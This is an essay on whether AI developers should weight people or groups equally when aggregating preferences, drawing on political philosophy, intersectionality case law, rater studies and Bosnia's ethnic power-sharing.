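Sharing a language doesn't make the 100 speakers an agent in this sense, because they have no procedure for making decisions together. They could become an agent by setting up a language council, but it would be strange if this alone raised their weight in the developer's calculation. A rule that gave votes only to groups that are agents would include an oil company but exclude an unorganised language community.

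List and Pettit accept normative individualism and think group agents should have only those rights that benefit individuals. They would also give organised groups fewer rights than people have, because such groups are powerful. Their theory explains how a council can sign an agreement with a developer and answer for breaking it, but it doesn't show that the council's welfare should be counted in addition to its members'.

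The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović thinks that groups such as nations and linguistic communities can have value apart from what they contribute to anyone's life. The philosopher Charles Taylor similarly argues that the French language in Quebec deserves preservation as a collective good, beyond its usefulness to people who might want to speak it. These views differ from individualism in practice when a language is disappearing. Suppose all 100 speakers would be slightly better off on balance if they and their children switched to the majority language. An individualist would have no objection to the switch, but Jovanović could still say that something valuable would be lost.

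The individualist can explain some of our unease about this case. People who aren't born yet might have wanted the language, and Lyon's argument lets us count them. But if nobody now or later would be worse off without the language, it is hard to say who has a complaint. Critics of group rights point out that a group doesn't feel anything itself, though its members can.

A developer who was persuaded by Jovanović would need to add a term to the person-level sum:

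W = Σ_i d_i + Σ_g v_g

where d_i is what person i gains or loses and v_g is what group g gains or loses in its own right. In the example, support wins if the language community's v_g is above 7 and the other group's is zero. Nothing in this formula requires every group to have the same v_g, and it still counts each person's gains and losses equally. The group-level rule does something different. It has no term for the group's own interest and instead gives each member a larger weight when the group is smaller. So even the view that groups matter in themselves doesn't lead to one group one vote.

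### Control over a community's own affairs

Group agency matters more when a community wants control over something that belongs to it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives Indigenous peoples the right to maintain their own institutions and not to have their cultures destroyed. Suppose an Indigenous council holds recordings of its people's ceremonies and asks a developer not to train a model on them. The developer shouldn't decide by adding up how much everyone else would gain from the recordings, just as it shouldn't hold a vote on whether to train on someone's private diary.

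This gives the council a say over its own recordings, however few people it represents, but no extra weight in decisions about how the chatbot treats everyone else. It also does not require the developer to make the model good at the community's language. For such claims, Patten distinguishes in *Cultural Success* between a right to fair treatment and a right to have one's culture succeed, and finds the second generally implausible. A developer might owe a small language a fair share of its effort, but not whatever it takes to keep the language alive.

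### Why ratings can miss shared interests

If both answers in an RLHF comparison are in English, the rater can't express a preference for an answer in Welsh. People who can't use the model because it doesn't work in their language are also unlikely to become raters, so their interests may be missing from the data however the developer weights it.

Even a rater who sees answers in the small language judges them one at a time, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a whole school or village used the model. It also doesn't measure the effect on people who never use a chatbot but care whether the public culture respects their language, an interest that Margalit and Raz consider important to well-being.

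A developer could ask speakers how much they personally would gain if everyone in their community had access. This is different from asking how much the community would gain. If each of the 100 speakers correctly answered the second question with 20, their answers would add up to 2,000, a hundred times the real total. People may struggle to answer even the first question about a technology they haven't tried, so a trial in one town might reveal more than a survey.

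Group votes don't solve these problems. If the speakers report a gain of only 0.02 because they can't yet picture how they would use the model, they also lose under the group-level rule, because the average of 0.02 and −0.03 is negative.

### Who can speak for a group

When ratings are inadequate, developers can consult people who know the group's situation. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) examines when those people need to be members of the group. She distinguishes deliberation, in which representatives in a democratic assembly work out what would be good for people and where their interests conflict, from aggregation, in which they settle the remaining conflicts by voting.

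An outsider can represent a group well in a vote. For example, a right-handed politician who fears losing left-handed voters will vote for their interests. But deliberation requires someone to notice the group's problems and explain them, so an assembly discussing the design of surgical instruments should hear from left-handed people.

Mansbridge thinks members have the greatest advantage over outsiders in representing a group when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked out positions on the issue. In 1993 a US senator tried to renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag by attaching an amendment to a bill. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to defeat the amendment. The issue hadn't come up in her election campaign, and without her the amendment would probably have passed unnoticed. Similarly,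 a speaker of a small language might notice that a model's usual word for her people is an old insult, while an outsider who checked the grammar would miss it.

Members also have an advantage as representatives when a group distrusts outsiders. In the early 1970s, Senator Birch Bayh suggested clearer wording for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights under the US constitution. Activists distrusted Bayh and his staff and rejected the wording. The states never ratified the amendment, partly because its effects were unclear. Mansbridge thinks a woman senator might have persuaded the activists.

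Members of a group don't always represent it well. Mansbridge cites a study of New Hampshire, where many women sat in the legislature but most didn't see themselves as acting for women. Other research found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black, but found no such effect for women. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge repeats that whether a group needs representatives from among its members depends on the context. Because AI is new, many groups probably haven't worked out what they want from it, so for now the case for including their members is fairly strong.

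One member may in theory be enough to bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but Mansbridge thinks disadvantaged groups often need more in practice. Several members can develop ideas together, find the confidence to disagree with the majority, and show that the group has more than one view. A proportional panel of 20 from the 1,000 people in the example would include two speakers of the small language. If only ten people spoke it, the panel would probably include none, and the developer would have good reason to add one or two.

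A small group can have extra seats in a discussion without having extra weight in the decision. Mansbridge holds that when interests conflict, each group's power should be proportional to its numbers, which she describes as equivalent to one person one vote. A developer could therefore give small groups more than their proportional share of places on a panel that drafts the options, then count every person equally when choosing among those options.

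## What happens to people who belong to several groups?

A developer who reserves one place on a panel for Black users and one for women can fill them with a Black man and a white woman. The panel would then include no Black women, even though they belong to both groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" for problems like this, where a combination of attributes matters in a way that no single attribute does. She developed the idea in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), using cases that Black women had brought against their employers.

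### The case against General Motors

General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession in the 1970s, the company laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, arguing that the seniority system perpetuated the effects of the company's earlier discrimination.

The court ruled in 1976 that the plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company, but the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The court worried about creating many new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of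 permutation and combination".

Crenshaw replied that such a ruling protects Black women only when their experience matches that of white women or Black men. She added that a white man's claim of reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, since his employer may treat both white women and Black men well. She found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for that reason. Some courts accepted Black women's claims, including a federal appeals court in 1980.

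### How equal averages can hide a gap

The same thing can happen when a developer averages reward scores by group. Suppose an option gives these scores to four equally large sets of people:

| | Urban | Rural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Men | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Women and men both average 0.6, and so do urban and rural people. A group-level rule that uses either attribute alone therefore treats the option as perfectly equal, although half the people score 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The rule misses what statisticians call an interaction, which is the difference between a cell's score and the score predicted from its separate attributes. Here the predicted score is 0.6 for every cell, and the interactions are plus or minus 0.2.

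An equal option would instead give everybody 0.55. A max-min rule over women and men, or over urban and rural people, picks the unequal option by 0.6 to 0.55. A max-min rule over the four cells picks the equal option by 0.55 to 0.4. A person-level rule can also pick the equal option, without using data on anybody's gender or address. If people's scores are comparable, the power mean over persons at p = −1 is 0.53 for the unequal option and 0.55 for the equal one.

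Interactions can be very large in practice. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' face recognition systems. *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong 2022) reports that the error rates were 0 to 0.3% for white men, 1.7 to 7.1% for white women, 0.7 to 12% for Black men and 20.8 to 34.7% for Black women. The highest rates for white women and Black men add up to 19.1%, less than the lowest rate for Black women.

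### Three ways of handling categories

The sociologist Leslie McCall sorted research on intersectionality by its attitude to categories. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, distinguishes three approaches:

- Anticategorical research rejects fixed categories as fictions that help to produce inequality.
- Intracategorical research studies one neglected group in depth, often through interviews or life stories.
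- Intercategorical research adopts existing categories provisionally and compares all the groups they create.

A developer who wants to give groups votes can't take the anticategorical approach, because group voting requires assigning each person to exactly one group. Interviewing rural women about what a chatbot gets wrong would be intracategorical, and comparing scores across all four cells of the table would be intercategorical.

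McCall used the intercategorical approach to study 1989 wages in American cities. In Dallas, the overall wage gap between men and women was smaller than the urban average, but it was larger than average among people with a college education and smaller among people without one. Detroit had the opposite pattern, with a larger gap overall and a smaller one among the college-educated. In Miami the gap was smaller than average at both levels of education, and in St. Louis it was larger at both. So the overall figure was misleading in two of the four cities and adequate in the other two. McCall treats complex differences between groups as a hypothesis to test, and allows that broad groups may sometimes describe the situation well enough.

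### 720 cells for 1,000 raters

The obvious fix is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnic groups, four levels of education and six religions make 720 combinations. With 1,000 raters, the average combination has 1.4 raters. If each rater were equally likely to fall into any combination, about 180 would be empty and about 250 would have a single rater.

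Real populations are spread less evenly across cells. Suppose 500 of the raters fall into 20 common cells of 25 people each, and the other 500 are each alone in a cell. If every occupied cell has equal weight, the 500 raters in common cells together get 20/520 of the total weight, or 3.8%, and each lone rater counts 25 times as much as a rater in a common cell. A lone rater who misread the question or clicked at random would get the same extra weight.

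If individual ratings have variance σ², the variance of the equally weighted average is

(σ² / 520²) × (20 × 1/25 + 500 × 1) ≈ σ² / 540

so 1,000 raters provide only as much precision as a plain average of 540. The 200 empty cells have no influence at all. A max-min rule over cells does even worse, because the lowest cell will almost certainly be one dissatisfied person.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate that a fairness audit in Europe might have to cover 2,592 groups, even without dividing people by age. The court in *DeGraffenreid* was right that combinations multiply, but that was a poor reason to ignore a combination for which the evidence was plain.

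### Borrowing strength from other cells

Multilevel models offer a compromise between separate averages for tiny cells and no cells at all. A typical model first predicts each cell's score from its separate attributes, for example from how women in general and rural people in general respond. It then adjusts the prediction towards the cell's own ratings, and adjusts it further when there are more of them:

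estimate = w × (cell's own average) + (1 − w) × (prediction from attributes)

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, σ² is the variance among people in the same cell, and τ² is the variance of the cells' true averages around their predicted values. If σ is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, a single rater gets a weight of 10%, and 25 raters together get 74%.

Suppose the true score for rural women is 0.4, but their attributes predict 0.6. If their ratings average 0.4, the model estimates 0.58 with one rater and 0.45 with 25. This keeps the developer from overreacting to one odd rating, but the model also understates a real disadvantage most in the groups with the fewest raters.

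The method assumes that the differences between cells and their predictions all come from one distribution, usually a bell curve. It therefore treats an unusual cell as noise until there is enough data. If only one rural woman has given ratings, 90% of the estimate for rural women comes from the responses of other women and other rural people. Crenshaw criticised courts for treating Black women in much the same way. However, evidence about a cell can overturn the model's starting assumption, whereas the court in *DeGraffenreid* refused to consider such evidence.

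A multilevel model gives better estimates for the cells, but the developer still has to choose whether to weight them equally or by population share.

### Do combinations of attributes change safety ratings?

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues used multilevel models to study how 252 raters in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters' backgrounds clearly mattered for some conversations. When a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed, 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the conversation unsafe.

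The models gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline, because some raters are stricter and some conversations more shocking than others. One version added up the effects of race, gender, age and education. Another also let the effects of gender, age and education differ by race. In the second, race and gender had little clear effect separately but a strong one together. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to do so.

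Yet the interactions hardly improved the predictions. The expected fit to new ratings rose by about 0.05%, and the share of variation explained by the raters' attributes and the phase of data collection rose from 28.1% to 29.7%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions predict about equally well, but they prefer the one with interactions because it gives a more detailed picture.

Both findings can be true because overall fit is an average over ratings, so a group with few raters barely affects it, even if the model describes that group badly. A developer who drops interactions because they don't improve overall fit is weighting groups by how much data they supply. But estimates for small groups are also the least reliable. There were 24 East Asian raters, including the men, and 10 Indigenous raters. Among people with no education beyond high school, Indigenous raters were an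 estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so there may be no difference.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) later recruited raters by combination of groups from the start. To build the DIVE dataset, they asked people in the United States and Britain how harmful they found 1,000 images that AI models had made from written prompts. They crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to get 30 combinations, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After they removed careless raters, 637 remained, or about 21 per combination.

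The researchers measured how far a group shares a distinctive view by dividing its members' agreement with one another by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for Generation Z raters (aged 18 to 27). It was about 1.4 for Black Generation Z raters, about 1.3 for Black raters aged 28 to 43, and only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over. A developer who treated all Black raters as one group would have missed this difference by age.

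Most combinations showed much less. Rastogi and colleagues report ratios for 31 pairs of attributes, such as age with ethnicity. Eight were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one or two. After correcting for the number of tests, only the ratios for the two younger Black groups remained significant. No combination of gender and age was significant even before the correction.

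These ratios measure agreement, not how harmful a group finds the images. Even in a group with a ratio of 1.4, many members disagree with one another, because agreement among all the raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The results fit McCall's advice to test for differences rather than assume them. In safety ratings of images, age and ethnicity are worth analyzing together, but gender and age probably aren't. Designing the sample by cell, as Rastogi and colleagues did, makes such tests far more reliable than hoping to get enough people from each combination. This is affordable with 30 cells, but 720 cells of 21 people would require about 15,000 raters.

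### Minorities within minorities

Some members of a group will disagree with the rest, however a developer draws the groups. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin warned in 1999 that special rights for cultural groups can harm women, because the leaders who speak for a group are often older men and many of the customs they want to protect concern family life. Okin wanted women, and young women in particular, to take a full part in negotiating such rights. Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, had argued in 1994 that a minority inside a minority needs rights against its own group, because the freedom to leave isn't enough protection when leaving means losing one's family and community.

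When each group gets one vote, the effect on dissenters depends on how the group's members reach their joint position. In the running example, with groups of 900, 90 and 10, imagine that everybody in the largest group wants option A, while the group of 90 favours B by 46 to 44 and the group of 10 favours B by 6 to 4. If each group votes for its majority's choice, B wins by two groups to one, although 948 people want A and only 52 want B. The 48 people in the smaller groups who want A have in effect added weight to B.

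The group-level formula avoids that result because it averages the members' views. With votes scored as 1 for A and −1 for B, the three groups average 1, −0.02 and −0.2, and A wins comfortably. So a developer who wants equal group weights should average the members' answers within each group instead of asking each group for a single verdict. But an average protects dissenters only if they can answer freely. A developer who consults a religious council instead of the religion's members gets a single verdict whatever the formula.

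Crenshaw discusses a second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, about who may speak for a group. Moore, a Black woman, accused her employer of discriminating in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held 70 to 77% of the lowest supervisory posts, Black men 9 to 11%, white women 2 to 3% and Black women 0 to 2%. The court refused to let Moore represent all the women at the company. It reasoned that she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman and might not represent white women adequately.

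Crenshaw answered that a white woman might be no better at representing all women, and that the white woman's complaint would sound more general only because she did not need to mention her race. The ruling also left Moore with statistics on Black women alone, and the numbers were too small to prove anything. The court noted that promoting two more Black women would have brought the total up to the expected level. A developer with 1.4 raters per cell likewise has too little data to draw conclusions about each cell.

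Crenshaw would let people who face several kinds of disadvantage represent those who face only one. On this view, if a panel has a single seat for women, a Black woman is at least as suitable for it as a white woman. She might not share white women's concerns, though, and a panel with room for both would be better.

### Do finer groups answer the critique?

Kong thinks that dividing people more finely misses Crenshaw's point. Crenshaw was concerned with how racism and sexism work together, but many computer scientists treat intersectionality as a matter of equal statistics for every combination of attributes. Adding a row for Black women to a table of error rates shows that face recognition fails on them but doesn't explain why. It fails partly because the training images contain few Black women, which Kong traces to the people and institutions that produce the data.

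The table may also leave out some groups, and combining recorded attributes can't reveal a group that the system never recorded. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar who sets off airport body scanners whichever button the operator presses, because the only choices are male and female.

Kong also argues that if developers protect every combination of attributes, they have no reason to stop dividing people into smaller groups, but if they stop earlier, they must justify where they stop. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already create more than a billion groups. For example, a company's past employees might have done well if they were Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees, but badly if they were Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. The second group might need protection, or the pattern might be a coincidence.

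The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed covering only groups large enough to measure reliably. Kong objects that a group may be rare in the data because of the oppression the audit is supposed to detect. She would start by analyzing which kinds of oppression affect a system's users. People will disagree about that too, and their disagreement can't be resolved by setting a minimum sample size, but they can argue about it openly.

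Himmelreich and colleagues also worry about small groups, but treat the problem as one that better measurement can reduce. They criticise Kearns and colleagues' formula, which multiplies each group's gap in performance by the group's share of the data. If the maximum permitted result is 0.01, a system can pass even if it is wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data.

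Their alternative holds every group to the same minimum and allows for uncertainty. If a model is accurate for a share m of the n people tested in a group, the range of plausible values is roughly

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

If accuracy is 80%, the range is 78 to 82% for a group of 1,000 and 59 to 100% for a group of 10. A cautious auditor would certify the bottom of the range for the worst group, so the group of 10 would keep the certified figure at or below 59%. This gives the developer a reason to collect more data about small groups. An optimistic auditor would use the top of the range, which can reward a developer for not collecting more data. However, when Himmelreich and colleagues ran simulations on 18 public datasets, both the cautious and the optimistic figures tended to rise as data was added.

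This method makes moderately small groups manageable, but it fails for the smallest. If a group has one member, accuracy for that group is either 0 or 100%, and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Himmelreich and colleagues present their measures as illustrations and accept that fairness will probably require more than estimating a model's properties.

Kong goes further, questioning whether equal rates are fair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme and it admits a third of each group, ten white men and one Black woman get in. Kong thinks the programme may need to admit two or all three of the women, because the field has long excluded people like them. This argument depends on the group's history of exclusion, so it doesn't extend to every small group.

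### Where dividing leads

If a developer keeps dividing the population until each group contains one person, the number of groups (G) equals the number of people (N), and each group's size (n_g) is 1. Each person's weight under the group-level rule, 1/(G × n_g), is then 1/N, the same as under the person-level rule.

The progression to that result is far from smooth. Suppose each of several unrelated attributes splits 1,000 people into groups of 90% and 10%. The table shows what happens as a developer crosses more of these attributes and gives every cell equal weight.

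| Attributes crossed | Cells | Largest cell | Smallest cell | Weight of a person in the smallest cell, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 900 | 100 | 9 times |
| 2 | 4 | 810 | 10 | 81 times |
| 3 | 8 | 729 | 1 | 729 times |
| Enough to tell everyone apart | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Equal |

With three attributes, one person holds an eighth of the total weight. Dividing people into finer groups therefore makes individual weights much more unequal before it makes them equal. A developer who stops in between gives enormous weight to anyone with a rare combination of attributes, and would need to justify stopping there. Person-level weights need no such justification, and when combined with an aggregation rule that has some aversion to inequality, they already take account of the low scores of the rural women and urban men in the four-cell example.

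Comparing groups still helps to find causes, as it does in health research. Each woman in the General Motors case lost her job because of when the company had hired her, but finding out why no Black woman had been hired early required looking at the hiring record for Black women as a group.

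## Are the group categories arbitrary or essentializing?

A group-level rule requires someone to define the groups first, and critics object to the resulting categories on two grounds. They say the categories are arbitrary, because a developer who chose different boundaries could get a different result from the same votes. They also say the categories are essentializing, meaning that they treat all members of a group as if they shared one fixed nature or outlook. A set of categories can have one fault without the other. Sorting people by birth month, for example, would be arbitrary but need not assume that people born in the same month share an outlook.

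### The same votes under different boundaries

Suppose 80 of 100 people live in the north and 20 in the south. Seventy northerners want option A, while the other ten northerners and all the southerners want B. The same 100 people also belong to two religions of 50 members each, and each religion splits 35 to 15 in favour of A.

| What the developer counts | Average support for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
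| 100 persons | 70% | A |
| Two regions, equally weighted | (87.5% + 0%) / 2 = 44% | B |
| Two religions, equally weighted | (70% + 70%) / 2 = 70% | A |

Everyone's views are the same in every row. Averaging by religion gives the same result as counting persons because the religions are the same size, but unequal groups can change the result a lot in either direction. If one supporter of B forms one group and the other 99 people form the second, average support for A across the two groups falls to 35%. If the group of one is a supporter of A instead, it rises to 85%.

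Boundaries drawn by lot would rarely reverse the result. If a lottery had decided which 20 people live in the south, about 14 of them would want A, and B would win the regional vote only if three or fewer did. A boundary that reverses the result therefore almost certainly follows a real disagreement. The stronger objection to the categories as arbitrary is that people disagree along many real lines at once, and a developer can't learn from the votes which of those lines should define the groups that get equal weight.

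A reason for choosing one set of groups over another has to come from outside the votes, and the obvious one is relevance to the topic. Region might matter to which dialect a chatbot uses, and religion to what it tells people about fasting. There is some evidence that relevance varies by topic. When Wu and colleagues used one of their models to forecast survey answers, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender brought the forecasts 0.199 closer to the real answers on health and environmental questions, but only 0.023 closer on the full range of questions.

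Whoever chooses the partition for each question has a lot of power. A developer who has seen the votes in the table can get either result by calling the question regional or religious. Fixing the partition before anyone votes would prevent this, and publishing the winner under several other partitions would at least show readers when the choice changed the result.

Groups can still be arbitrary when software finds them in the votes, as Polis does. Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to 2,836 French voters who had said which of the 12 presidential candidates in 2007 they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the approval of 47% of them, from across the political spectrum. The method ranked him 11th because of where it happened to divide the voters, and ranked a candidate with more concentrated support first.

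### Does a category have an outlook?

In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker (2002) uses the term "groupism" for the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as uniform blocs with clear boundaries and their own purposes. He thinks the habit comes from confusing groups with categories. A category is a label that fits certain people, while a group, in his demanding sense, is a set of people who interact, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is "at best a potential basis" for a group, and how far its members become one varies over time. A war may unite people who had given little thought to their shared ethnicity, and the unity may fade afterwards.

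Talking about groups can also help create them. Brubaker points out that nationalist leaders who speak for "the" members of an ethnicity are trying to create a united group, and sometimes they succeed. He criticises scholars who adopt the leaders' picture as a description, but not the leaders themselves, since creating groups is their job. A developer who gave each religion one vote would go further than those scholars. Religious leaders would have a new reason to tell members how to rate a chatbot's answers, and people with no religion would need a label before anyone counted them.

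Brubaker doesn't deny that race and ethnicity are real and can cause harm. Racial classification can determine how an official or an employer treats people even if races don't exist as bounded groups. Under his argument, a developer can still check whether a chatbot treats people worse because of a label. But the argument is a reason not to assume that people who share the label want the same thing.

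The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument in *Identity and Violence* (2006). Everybody belongs to many categories, and Sen thinks people can reason about which of them matters in a given situation. A Hutu from Kigali whom others urge to kill Tutsis is also a Rwandan, an African, a labourer and a human being. Sen believed that pressing people into a single identity makes them easier to turn against one another. A partition gives everyone a single identity, so when the groups are regions, someone who cares about a question as a nurse still votes on it as a southerner.

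Critics who make this charge often target the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who proposed in 1990 that oppressed groups should have their own representation and a veto over policies that directly affect them. Her list of such groups in the United States included women, Jews, old people and the working class, which have little in common as groups. Kuchem (2020), in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, argues that Young's categories are arbitrary and inconsistent, that she essentializes some of the groups, and that she doesn't take the complexity of pluralism seriously enough. Kuchem prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, which starts from people's sense of being a "we". For Gilbert, two people walking together form a group because they are jointly committed to the walk, so either may complain if the other wanders off.

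Gilbert's account would rule out most of the groups that AI researchers use. People aged 35 to 54 have no joint commitments as a group, and neither do Protestants in Europe. But it would also rule out some groups that people have good reasons to track, such as wheelchair users, who face shared obstacles such as stairs even if they have never met.

Young later answered part of the criticism in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), where she defined groups by position in a social structure rather than by a shared identity. People in the same position tend to notice similar problems, but they may draw opposite conclusions about what to do. This definition avoids essentialism but weakens the case for group votes. If members share experiences and not opinions, a developer should make sure to hear from them, but they have no common opinion that a group vote could represent.

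Stewart concedes even more to the critics, accepting that groups are socially constructed and malleable, often with fluid membership, but she still holds that inequality between them does harm. The two claims are compatible. A national border is also a human invention that can move, and it still determines which schools a child can attend. But fluid membership makes group averages harder to interpret. If successful people tend to leave a category, its average falls even when nobody in it has become worse off.

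The group-level formula averages whatever the members say, so it doesn't essentialize anyone. The north's 87.5% accounts for the ten northerners who want B. A developer essentializes a group by inferring its members' views from the label instead of asking them, or by letting one person or one model represent them all. Whether that is a serious mistake depends on how well the label predicts the members' views.

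### How much do categories predict?

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how well ten commercial language models match 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They took questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, put each to every model 20 times, and used the model's most frequent answer. For one person and one question,

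match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and a person's score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered. The overall averages ran from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's score from their country and 15 social attributes, including income, education, religion, age and occupation. These explained between 27.8% and 42.8% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. That is a lot for survey research, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Predicting a person's score from their country and all 15 attributes gives a typical error only 15 to 24% smaller than guessing the average for everybody.

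Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8%, about as much as the 15 attributes together or more. The differences between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to resemble the whole survey, so they don't arise merely because some countries have more graduates or churchgoers. Interactions between attributes added little for nearly all the models, so in these data a person's separate attributes predict the score about as well as their combination does.

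The widest gap between countries was 0.0896, between Sweden, which the models matched best, and Bulgaria, which they matched worst. On a question with answers from 0 to 10, that is a difference of about one point. Other gaps were smaller:

| Comparison | Gap in average match |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants and the worst-matched religions (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 |
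| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

These results support checking whether models serve some groups worse, since richer and better educated people consistently scored better. They are weaker evidence about whether members of a group think alike, because the score measures how close a person's answer is to a model's, not what the person thinks. If a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 both get 0.6. A category could therefore predict opinions better or worse than it predicts the score.

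The choice of questions also affects how much a category appears to explain. On 21 questions about basic personal values, such as how much people resemble someone who values security or adventure, country explained much less for most of the models than it did when the survey also asked about topics like climate policy and the European Union. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions partly pick up each country's politics and media. Someone could therefore make nations' outlooks look more or less distinct by selecting the questions.

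Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight countries by population because they didn't want the largest countries to drive the results. Their overall average runs over respondents, so each country counts in proportion to the number of people interviewed there. Two countries with equal samples have equal weight even if one has a hundred times as many inhabitants, but this isn't one country one vote, because a country with a larger sample counts for more.

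They acknowledge the limits of their categories. They left out people who gave their gender as "other" because there were too few, and they warn that a majority profile for a country does not show the country's minorities. Those minorities may have something in common that no standard survey category captures.

### When models speak for groups

Developers increasingly ask language models to predict what members of a group would say, which is cheaper than asking the members. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individuals would label texts, for example as offensive or not. Including people's demographic details improved the predictions, but mostly because the details let the models identify particular raters from the training data. The models learned little about how demographics relate to the labels.

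Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to give a narrower range of answers than real members of a group do. They also tended to answer as outsiders imagine a group rather than as its members describe themselves. The researchers trace both tendencies to training. Text on the internet seldom states its author's identity, so much of what a model learns about, for example, blind people comes from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

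Wu and colleagues reduced the flattening by averaging several viewpoints for each group in their forecasts instead of using only one. They compared forecasts from both versions with real people's survey answers for about 724,000 combinations of group and question. Using several viewpoints cut the average distance between forecasts and answers by 29.9% for groups, from 0.381 to 0.267, and by 32.9% for whole countries. The groups were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from allowing for disagreement within them.

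The categories still have some use, because forecasts usually got worse when the researchers removed demographic information and kept only the variety of viewpoints. But this doesn't prove that the invented viewpoints resemble those of real people, since a mixture of wrong opinions can still produce roughly the right percentages. Wu and colleagues also use a model to discard combinations of attributes that seem implausible, and they acknowledge that this filter can remove real minorities.

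Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce the links between a group's answers to different survey questions, as well as the answers to each question. Suppose half of a population supports a carbon tax and half supports a ban on abortion. A model could reproduce both figures and still be badly wrong about whether the same people support both. The study tested two techniques, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One technique told a small model which group to answer for. The other used versions of the model trained on posts from online forums where members of each group answer questions.

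The trained versions came closer on individual questions, and the instructed model did marginally better on the links between questions, but neither reproduced the links well. The test is rather coarse because it calculates the links from the averages of ten overlapping groups rather than from individuals' answers. Still, a developer who wants to replace a group's members with a simulation has reason to check more than one question at a time.

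### Bosnia's three peoples

Categories can do more damage when a constitution contains them. The 1995 peace agreement that ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina named three "constituent peoples": Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), each people has five of the 15 seats in the House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament, and one of the three seats in the Presidency. Representatives of each people can block decisions. In the 2013 census, Bosniacs were 50% of the population, Serbs 31% and Croats 15%, so a Croat has more than three times a Bosniac's weight in the House of Peoples.

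Everybody else belongs to the "Others", who include Jews and Roma as well as people who declare no affiliation, perhaps because their parents come from different peoples. The Others made up 3.7% of the population, or about 130,000 people, and they can't stand for election to either body. The Serb members must also come from Republika Srpska, one of the country's two main parts, and the Bosniac and Croat members from the other, the Federation. By the census figures, this rule excludes roughly another 250,000 people who belong to a constituent people but live in the wrong part of the country, such as Serbs in the Federation.

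Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rules. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that barring them from standing for election had no objective and reasonable justification and was therefore discriminatory. It reached similar conclusions in four later cases, including a 2014 case brought by Azra Zornić, who wanted to stand simply as a citizen.

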